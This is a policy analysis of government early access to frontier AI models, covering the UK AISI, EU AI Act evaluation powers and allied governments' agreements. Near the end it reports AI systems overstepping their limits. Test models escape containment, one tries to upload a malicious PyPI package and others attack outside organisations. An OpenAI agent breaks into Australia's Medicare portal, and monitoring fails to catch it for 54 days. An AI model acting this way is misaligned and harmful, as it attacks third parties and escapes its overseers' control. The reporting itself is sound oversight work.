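Britain spent early and heavily on AISI. The taskforce that became AISI started with £100 million, while Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for its first year. Stan notes that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world. The money helped AISI hire technical specialists who could have earned more in industry, and enough of them to be useful to companies as well as ministers. A developer that gives AISI a model gets back a list of faults found by these specialists.

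AISI also made itself easy to work with by publishing its methods. Several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. A company that has connected a model to Inspect for one tester has less work to do for the next, which partly answers the objection Clegg raised in 2024.

AISI's lack of regulatory power probably helped too, because developers could show it an embarrassing weakness without handing evidence to a regulator that could fine them. The drawback is that AISI can only advise when it finds a serious danger.

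The effect of intelligence ties is harder to assess. AISI works with the NCSC, and British and American intelligence agencies have trusted each other with secrets for decades. That trust must make it easier for American officials to accept British testing, and it may have helped bring about the October reversal. But it did not prevent the June ban or the September request.

AISI kept all these advantages between August and September. It had the same money, staff and software when it tested GPT-6 Astra as when it went without Mythos 5.1. The July accident could have damaged confidence in AISI, though the administration official did not give this as a reason. Britain had made itself valuable to the developers, but the decision about access had moved to people who were less interested in what it could offer them.

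This makes AISI harder for other governments to copy. Good testers are still the best way to persuade a company to share a model, and there is little point in receiving one without them. But a new institute would also need an understanding with the US government about when it may start testing, and should negotiate it before a launch is imminent.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, support standards for government purchasing, and do more research on how to check what AI systems and their developers are doing. These steps would keep the institute useful if it lost access again, but they would not replace that access, because a private British tester would need the same permission to see an unreleased American model.

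### Should access be a legal duty?

The government has promised legislation before. In its reply to the 2024 committee report, it agreed that Britain needed AI-specific laws and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing. The change was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so it might not have given the institute the power to demand access to a model.

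By November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of a power to halt a release. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, had asked for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

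Their case is partly about reliability, since a company can stop cooperating without breaking any law. A legal duty would also cover developers that do not cooperate now, and it could attach consequences to test results. In January an MP asked what the government could do to delay or ban a model that AISI thought might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan replied that the government preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, through the laws for each sector. That approach is reasonable for a medical chatbot, but it comes late for a model that could help somebody make a weapon the day it is released.

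At the July hearing, Narayan made the main argument against a duty. He said Britain was limited in what it could demand of these companies because they were not British. Its ability to see their models was "very tenuous", and it had kept that ability through "capability, not statute". He wanted anyone proposing a change to weigh it against a system that had worked. He also pointed out that very capable models were coming out of China, where British law could not reach their developers.

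A legal duty to provide access could also make cooperation worse. AISI's most useful tests have depended on regular meetings, non-public tools and quick answers from the developer's engineers. A law can require a company to provide a connection to a model, but requiring the company to be helpful is much harder. eWeek notes that Parliament would also have to decide whether the tests covered only the base model or an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection.

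The events of 2026 suggest that a duty would have helped less than its supporters hope. In June Anthropic was under an American order backed by criminal penalties, and it would almost certainly have obeyed it over a British one. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first. A British law would most naturally apply to models offered to British customers, so it would not have covered that launch.

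A British law requiring a test before sale might have made a difference to the September request, which had no reported penalty behind it. A developer that wanted to sell a model in Britain could have told the White House that the law required the test. It could also have postponed the British launch while Americans used the model. The law would work best on a company with a lot to lose in Britain. Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London, is more exposed than the other developers.

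The UK government has not chosen among possible interventions. Narayan (2026) told the committee in a letter on 23 September that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham proposed four principles for AI, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, potentially from inside the companies. An AISI employee working in a developer's office might see a model months before launch. But Burnham offered the principles as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and such a post would need the developer's agreement and probably the US government's.

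A narrower law could require any developer selling a frontier model in Britain to disclose whether AISI tested it before release, which version it tested, and for how long. A company could comply with a paragraph in its system card and would not have to share American secrets with Britain. The law would not give AISI access to a model that the US government wanted to withhold, but MPs would no longer have to rely on newspapers to find out that AISI had not received it.

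## Extending access to the European Union

The European Commission can legally order a developer to give it access to a model. The British and American testing institutes have no such power, yet both have usually seen new models before any EU body. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get a Mythos model until about September. Part of the reason is that the Commission could not enforce its rights until 2 August 2026. EU law also ties most of a developer's duties to placing a model on the EU market, and Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on sale there.

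### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office normally begins by requesting documents. The Commission can request the technical records a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers across the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The article mentions an alert from the Scientific Panel as one likely trigger. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes the panel as 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office.

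The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They let the Commission request much more than the hosted connection that developers usually give testers, including the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during use. The Commission may also request all the access that the developer's own employees have, and it can require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

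A demand for access would go roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
2. The Commission sends a request for information, with a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It can skip this step if it is investigating a systemic risk.
3. The AI Office consults the AI Board, where the member states are represented.
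4. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It checks their security arrangements and any contracts they had with developers in at least the past 12 months. The developer can raise concerns about an expert.
5. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the kind of access, the technical conditions and the deadline.
6. The developer provides the access or risks a fine.

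The rules set no fixed length for most of this process. Suppose the Commission gives a developer two weeks to answer, spends two weeks assessing the answers and consulting the Board, and allows two more weeks to set up the access. If the Commission starts on the day the model goes on sale, its evaluators get the model six weeks after the public does. The AI Act reserves no period before release for the AI Office, whereas Executive Order 14409 offers the US government up to 30 days.

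The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The €15 million figure therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to a passage of the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

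These powers are strong, but they may make developers more cautious. A company that gives AISI access to a model keeps the weights and can normally see what the testers do. The Commission can require it to give up both protections. The access has to suit the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission would probably need a good reason to ask for weights when a hosted connection would be enough.

### Which duties apply before release

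Developers must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before placing them on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The developer does this evaluation itself or pays someone else to do it, and does not have to give the AI Office access to the model first.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, adds a duty to report. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time they place it on the market. The report covers the model's risks, tests and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the release acceptable. This amounts to a briefing, which may arrive as late as the day of release. Under the Code, developers should also give outside evaluators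 "appropriate access", but RUSI notes that the Code does not define the term.

Anthropic, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the Code by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. But Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview in Europe. Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the AI Act, said this was why the EU had been sidelined, and that a market release would have brought binding duties.

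The Commission interpreted the Code more broadly. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 17 April that signatories had to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. If he was right, Anthropic had these duties for Mythos Preview, but it had taken them on voluntarily.

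Whether the Act itself applies depends on what the developer does with the model:

| Use of the model | Do the Act's duties apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer trains and tests it before any release | Generally not |
| The developer uses it internally | Yes, if the use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there |
| The developer supplies it to selected customers in the EU | Probably, even without a general release |
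| The developer supplies it only to customers outside the EU | Generally not |

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this exemption ends once a developer starts using a model internally, and that the Act can also apply when people in the EU use the output of an internal system. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Commission could have argued that Mythos Preview was already on the market if Anthropic relied on it to build or protect products that it sold in Europe. The Commission would have needed evidence from Anthropic to prove this, and in April it could not yet compel the company to provide any.

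The third answer follows from the Act's definition of supply, which includes providing a model free of charge as part of a commercial activity. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. If any of them used Mythos in the EU, the Act may have applied from that point, even if the general public could not buy the model.

### How Mythos reached Europe

Shortly after the April announcement, Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The Decoder reported that the talks had given BSI some understanding of how the model worked, but that the agency had not been able to test it. BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, saw the possible sale of such powerful tools on the open market as a question of national and European sovereignty. ENISA would not comment on whether it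 was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office had a regular dialogue with the company under the Code, but did not answer when asked whether this dialogue covered Mythos or whether the office had access to the model. By then AISI had tested the model and published its findings.

Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin nonprofit KIRA, said Europe had no plan for securing access to the best models. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, were more concerned that private companies were making decisions about access at all.

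On 6 May a committee of the European Parliament held a hearing on the risks of Mythos. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because of the short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told MEPs that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. She said her office's analysis had found significant capabilities in the model. Without access, the office must have based that analysis on other people's tests and Anthropic's own account. Around the same time, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

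George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's discussions with the Commission, wrote to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. He said the company had also begun contacting member states and wanted to help Europe defend its institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. MLex reported that ENISA later received two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra.

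In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA would be the first EU agency to get the model.

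The offer did not lead to immediate access because the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would handle the model securely. Then the June export control directive led Anthropic to shut off the newly released Mythos 5, and international partners were still waiting for access to it after the ban ended.

MEPs finally questioned Anthropic on 14 July. They had asked for its head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. According to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, Greenberg told them that Anthropic was working with the US government on a lasting framework that would give customers and governments predictability. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak told Politico that the hearing showed Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

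On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The confirmation came three months after Anthropic had released the model to selected partners, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), and about three months after Anthropic had promised the access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA's access still counted as early because Mythos 5 was not on general sale, but Anthropic had launched a newer model, Mythos 5.1, nine days before the announcement, and ENISA did not have it.

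### Access for defence and access for supervision

BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presented ENISA's access as an application of Article 55 of the AI Act. This is probably a mistake, because Article 55 sets duties for developers, while Article 92 gives the Commission the power to demand access to a model. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention an order.

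ENISA and the AI Office need access to a model for different reasons. ENISA can use Mythos 5 to learn what attackers may soon be able to do and to advise the operators of power grids or hospitals. The AI Office has to judge whether the company has found and reduced the model's risks. To do that, it may need internal test records and a version with reduced safeguards, which defenders often don't need. The Commission's September announcement covered only ENISA, so it is not evidence that the AI Office had Mythos 5.

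Some information may still pass between ENISA and the AI Office. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. A developer could reasonably worry that a flaw ENISA finds will end up in an enforcement file. The access agreement should therefore specify which findings ENISA may share with the AI Office, and in what detail. If it forbids sharing, the AI Office can still question the developer directly under Article 91. If it allows sharing, ENISA's tests could help with supervision, but the next developer may be more careful about what it gives ENISA.

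Access for ENISA does not automatically extend to the member states either. An agency such as the BSI would need to be included in ENISA's terms or make its own agreement. OpenAI contacted national governments directly, which suggests it expected to deal with them separately.

### Why Europe had to wait

Developers' reluctance to show models to a regulator probably affected who in Europe got the model, and on what terms, more than whether Europe got it at all. In the Mythos talks, Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, which has no power to punish it. But OpenAI answers to the same regulator as Anthropic, and it offered its cyber model to the Commission after only a few weeks of public pressure on its rival. The Decoder also argued that unwillingness to cooperate was not the main problem, because Anthropic had signed the Code.

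US restrictions explain part of the delay, but the June directive lasted only 18 days and did not cover Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had when it made its offer. Britain faced the same restrictions, but AISI was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, almost seven weeks before the Commission announced ENISA's access. The US may have treated Britain and the EU differently, but delays on the European side probably also contributed.

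One likely cause is security. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that in June a source told Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, that the priority was a framework that guaranteed "secure access" on the European side. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards before ENISA could start. The concern was justified, because around the time ENISA received Mythos 5, BDM reported, Anthropic disclosed that a badly configured test had let the model reach the open internet, where it tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. An agency that wants such a model should have an isolated test environment ready before it asks, or it will spend the first weeks after an offer building one.

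The EU's institutions were also short of staff. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June, but just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told an MEP that most of the unit had technical backgrounds. AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The year before, the AI Office had struggled to fill important posts. The Decoder described rigid pay scales and a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs, whereas AISI could pay above normal government rates. Some of the AI Office's own officials reportedly believed it lacked the staff and authority to respond to a major crisis.

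This is the best explanation for April, because no EU body had a record of useful testing like AISI's. US restrictions and the security arrangements are more convincing explanations for the wait between June and September.

The new enforcement powers may have helped at the end. ENISA's access became public less than six weeks after they took effect, and in May Regnier had threatened to use them. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, so the law was at most one source of pressure among several.

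### The planned investigations

The first real test of the AI Office's powers concerns accidents during developers' testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments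 they cannot escape.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

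Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies can argue that both took place during tests, which Article 2(8) exempts. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Apollo Research's argument about internal use would not help the Commission much if the models were only being tested, because Apollo accepts that the Act does not apply until after testing.

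The Commission's case would be stronger for a model already on sale. The exemption covers activity before a model enters the market, so a company would have difficulty relying on it for later tests. For an unreleased model, the Commission would need to show that the company had begun to use the model in a way that counts as placing it on the market, or persuade a court to read the exemption narrowly.

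The outcome matters for early access because a government gains the most from seeing a model before its release. If the exemption covers all testing before release, a developer could refuse an Article 92 request for any unreleased model, and the AI Office would depend on voluntary cooperation, as AISI does. If the Commission wins, it could ask to see some models months before launch.

The July regulation lets the Commission request information and evaluate models before it opens a formal investigation. Insufficient replies to an information request are one of the two grounds for an evaluation, so whether the AI Office asks for access to the models could depend on the companies' current replies. An adversarial investigation might make both companies less willing to share what the law does not require, so the Commission should agree on any voluntary access it still wants as early as possible.

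### Europe's response

On 7 July the Commission presented an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. The Commission and ENISA will write a European "blueprint" for access to advanced models, to help developers and European organisations decide who should get a model and on what terms. Sioli expected the blueprint to be important in choosing trusted users. It could save each hospital or bank from having to negotiate alone with a US developer. But because it is only guidance, it cannot make a developer share a model or stop the US government from objecting.

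The plan also addresses some of the weaknesses that slowed access in the summer. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to build a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan* promises the platform by the end of 2026. A separate EU capacity for evaluating models is due in 2027. Both would make it harder for a developer to object that Europe has nowhere safe to put a model and nobody to test it. Neither was available when ENISA was negotiating for access to Mythos.

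The June directive strengthened an older argument about dependence on American technology. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) said it was unwise to play down the episode and that European states should prioritize control of their digital dependencies. The Dutch MEP Dirk Gotink said the transatlantic partnership might not be as solid as Europeans had expected. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* rejected the popular description of the directive as a "kill switch" for Europe, noting that customers had lost two models while the rest of Anthropic's service kept running. That correction is fair for most businesses but less reassuring for cyber defenders, who wanted those two models because the others were weaker.

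Virkkunen argued that Europe could not depend only on foreign products for capabilities critical to its security. She accepted that building frontier models was expensive but expected that not building them would cost more. The Commission plans to use the EU's AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, and later much larger "Gigafactories". A European equity fund is meant to attract private investors, because public money alone would not be enough. The wider Tech Sovereignty Package includes a strategy for open-source software and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure.

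A European frontier model would give the EU or one of its members what the United States has now, a frontier developer under its own jurisdiction. But the funding is not yet in place, and if the model lagged behind American ones, Europe would still need to ask for access to those. For the next few years, the blueprint and the testing platform will probably do more to secure early access than the plans for independence.

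European officials also warned against waiting for either. The action plan advises organisations to start using tools they can already get, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told MEPs in May that companies were already doing this successfully with models less sophisticated than Mythos. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, urged governments not to neglect basic security. At the time, six of the 27 member states had still not passed laws to implement NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive for critical sectors.

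## Extending access to other allied governments

The governments of Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia gained early access to Claude Mythos Preview at the start of June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced it, to help them defend their systems. Unlike Britain, none of them is publicly known to have tested a named model before its launch, and they lack the EU's legal power to demand an unreleased model.

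In the table, an empty cell means that there is no public record.

| Government | Agreements with developers | What they promise | Access to Mythos Preview | Unreleased model tested under an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Anthropic, October 2025 | Exchange of information on evaluation methods | Yes, from June 2026 | Anthropic mentions early access but names no model |
| South Korea | Anthropic, June 2026; earlier arrangements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia | With Anthropic: safety tests in Korean, red teaming of agents, exchange of information on cyber threats | Yes, from June 2026 | |
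| Canada | Cohere, August 2025; reportedly also Anthropic | With Cohere: promotion of Canadian AI and its use in government | Yes, from June 2026 | |
| Australia | Anthropic, April 2026 | "Technical exchanges"; by Anthropic's account, also joint evaluations | Yes, from June 2026 | |
| Singapore | | | None as of May 2026 | |
| New Zealand | | | Reportedly for organisations there, from June 2026 | |

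### What the agreements promise

Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The institute's summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), describes an exchange of information and best practices on how companies evaluate their models. The institute could learn a lot about Anthropic's methods this way without using an unreleased model.

Australia's similar memorandum with Anthropic provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's own AI Safety Institute (Australian Government, 2026). It has no legal effect and commits neither side to future arrangements. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it would also share findings on new capabilities and take part in joint safety evaluations. It compared the memorandum to its arrangements with the US, the UK and Japan, where it said "early access and technical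 information sharing" had helped governments form an independent view.

The signed text does not mention unreleased models, although an Australian official might take that comparison as a promise of early access. The comparison is also the only sign that Japan has been given one to test. It is weak evidence because it groups Japan in a single phrase with Britain and the United States, which certainly had early access.

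South Korea's June 2026 memorandum is more specific. According to DigitalToday (2026), a Korean technology news site, Anthropic and the Korean AI Safety Institute will cooperate on safety evaluations of models and autonomous agents, including misuse risks in Korean. They will also look for vulnerabilities, some of them in the financial sector. Safeguards that work in English may fail in another language, and Anthropic can't easily get Korean-language testing from the British or American governments. The announcement did not specify whether the tests would happen before models are released.

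Canada is home to one developer, Toronto-based Cohere. CP24's *Ottawa signs agreement with Canadian AI startup* (2025) reports that the 2025 memorandum between Cohere and the Canadian government covers promoting Canadian technology and using AI in government. It therefore resembles a commercial partnership more than a testing agreement. In April 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). If these were the company's internal rules and procedures, Canada received something closer to a briefing than to model access.

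Some of these institutes would struggle to test a frontier model if they got one. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts the institute's staff at about 30, including part-timers, compared with about 60 at its American counterpart and 200 at the British one. Japan plans to roughly double the staff, but civil-service pay makes hiring difficult. The institute also has to work under the differing information policies of several organisations. This would probably worry a developer more than the staffing, since the developer needs to know whose rules protect its model. Australia's institute was still being set up in late May 2026.

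An ally that wants to test models before release should specify that access in its memorandum, because a developer could fulfill a promise of "technical exchanges" with a video call. If the memorandum promised a hosted connection to each new frontier model at least 14 days before launch, both sides could check whether the developer had complied.

### Who asked for Mythos, and what they were told

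Japan sought access to Anthropic's Mythos through the US government. On 12 May, representatives of its three largest banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was visiting the country. The American side signalled that it would consider their access favourably, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*, and the Japanese government also requested access on their behalf. On 13 May, Reuters reported that the banks were expected to get access in about two weeks (*Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026).

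Three weeks later, on 2 June, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions now had access. In a transcript published by Japan's Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she credited a commitment between the two finance ministries. She said the deal was formally between private companies, although government was taking the lead. White House officials had opposed a smaller expansion of Project Glasswing in late April, but her account suggests that by mid-May another part of the US government was helping to expand it, at least to Japan.

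Katayama also said that OpenAI had granted access to its GPT-5.5 model. She would not name the banks, because their contracts were with the developer, and said the Japanese government had paid nothing. She did not know when testing would begin. She said few companies can do all of this work in-house, so the banks' outside IT suppliers would have to take part. A developer negotiating access for a bank should therefore approve the bank's suppliers at the same time.

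On 11 May, officials from South Korea's science ministry, intelligence service and financial regulator met Anthropic's head of global policy, Michael Sellitto. They expressed interest in joining Glasswing and asked for information that would help them prepare before vulnerabilities became public. That information would be useful even to a government without access to the model.

South Korea's prospects of joining looked poor. DigitalToday cited the White House's opposition and the country's lack of a memorandum with Anthropic. Kim Myung-joo, head of the Korean AI Safety Institute, said that even countries with memoranda, such as Japan and Canada, had not been able to join. In the meantime, the ministry planned to run simulated attacks with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, and share the vulnerabilities it found. Some Korean companies were also using GPT-5.4-Cyber through OpenAI's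 access programme.

On 3 June the ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had secured access to Mythos. Reuters relayed a report that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were also included. Japan and South Korea took different routes but got the model in the same week, which suggests that their route mattered less than Washington's consent to the wider programme.

Canada's access went to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. In Australia, Anthropic briefed the Treasury and the Reserve Bank before offering access, Cyber Daily reported. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, then welcomed the expansion and said it included the Australian government and private companies, according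 to the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age.

The Australian government had welcomed the news, but the country's four biggest banks were still waiting for the model. The news site Capital Brief contacted nearly 40 companies and government agencies, and none would confirm having it. Japan, by contrast, had requested access mainly because of its banks.

The way Anthropic chose its partners may be part of the explanation. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, over three times the population of Australia, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Samsung can meet such a standard through its customers abroad, but a bank or power company that serves one medium-sized country probably can't. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before it could use the model, so work could start weeks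 after an announcement.

Singapore's government had no access to the model and had not been publicly promised any. *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026) reports that members of parliament asked about access on 5 May. According to Tech Wire Asia, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that the government did not have access and knew of no local bank that did. Officials were learning about the model from partners that had it. The financial regulator also called in the heads of major banks, and the cybersecurity agency asked owners of critical infrastructure to review their risks at board level.

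Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a list of countries that the Financial Times reported in June. The list included New Zealand, India, Switzerland and several EU members, but not Singapore. A country could be on it through a single company, so it does not show which governments got the model. NATO was reportedly to gain access too.

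The US issued the export control directive ten days after the expansion. It did not exempt US allies, including the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), according to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*. SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* reported that the South Korean participants had not yet put the model to practical use. The directive named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the allies had been promised Mythos Preview, so it is unclear exactly what each of them lost.

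The Economist compared the cut-off to a 1946 law that ended American nuclear cooperation with Britain. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain showed it could build its own bomb. The comparison is discouraging for nearly all allies, because they have no frontier developer. Their position is not much clearer now, because the White House has not disclosed whether foreign governments can be trusted partners under its August framework, as Axios noted.

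### What the international network does

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compare testing methods, run joint exercises and publish guidance on good practice. The network does not obtain unreleased models for its members.

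It has published three joint exercises:

| Date | Subject | Models | Led by | Also taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Two open-weight models | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea |
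| July 2025 | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Open-weight and closed models | UK, Singapore, Japan | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea |

The first two exercises tested models that were already public. Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, four months before the first test, and the second used open-weight models. Nothing suggests that the third exercise included an unreleased model either. Public models suited the purpose because the institutes wanted to find out whether they would get the same results from the same system, and they could test a public model without first negotiating confidentiality terms.

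The later exercises gave smaller institutes practice they could use if a developer offered them a model. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports that Australia drew on researchers from its national science agency for the language tests.

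The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise, although its institute, CAISI, receives more unreleased models than any other. The country has stayed in the network and hosted its December 2025 meeting in San Diego. In February 2026, NIST wrote that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. Smaller members can expect advice on methods from CAISI, but membership does not entitle them to access the models CAISI receives.

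Members also sign bilateral agreements. In May 2026, Australia and Britain agreed to share information on emerging capabilities and conduct joint research (Australian Government, 2026). Canada and South Korea signed a similar agreement in July (Canada NewsWire, 2026). Institutes could share test results under these agreements if the developer's confidentiality terms allow it.

### The Medicare breach

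An unreleased AI system can affect a government that has never been offered access to it. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia.

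It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June–12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August–10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10–19 September | 9 |

OpenAI's monitoring failed for the first 54 days. Its security team found the breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and may not have known about it before then. OpenAI then failed to brief the country concerned for another 29 days, despite having a written record of the incident. That same summer, the company was already talking privately to the NSA about its models' progress in cryptography.

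In its email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found and used to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

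The Australian government agreed that the agent had reached non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Its main complaint was the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems might also have been compromised.

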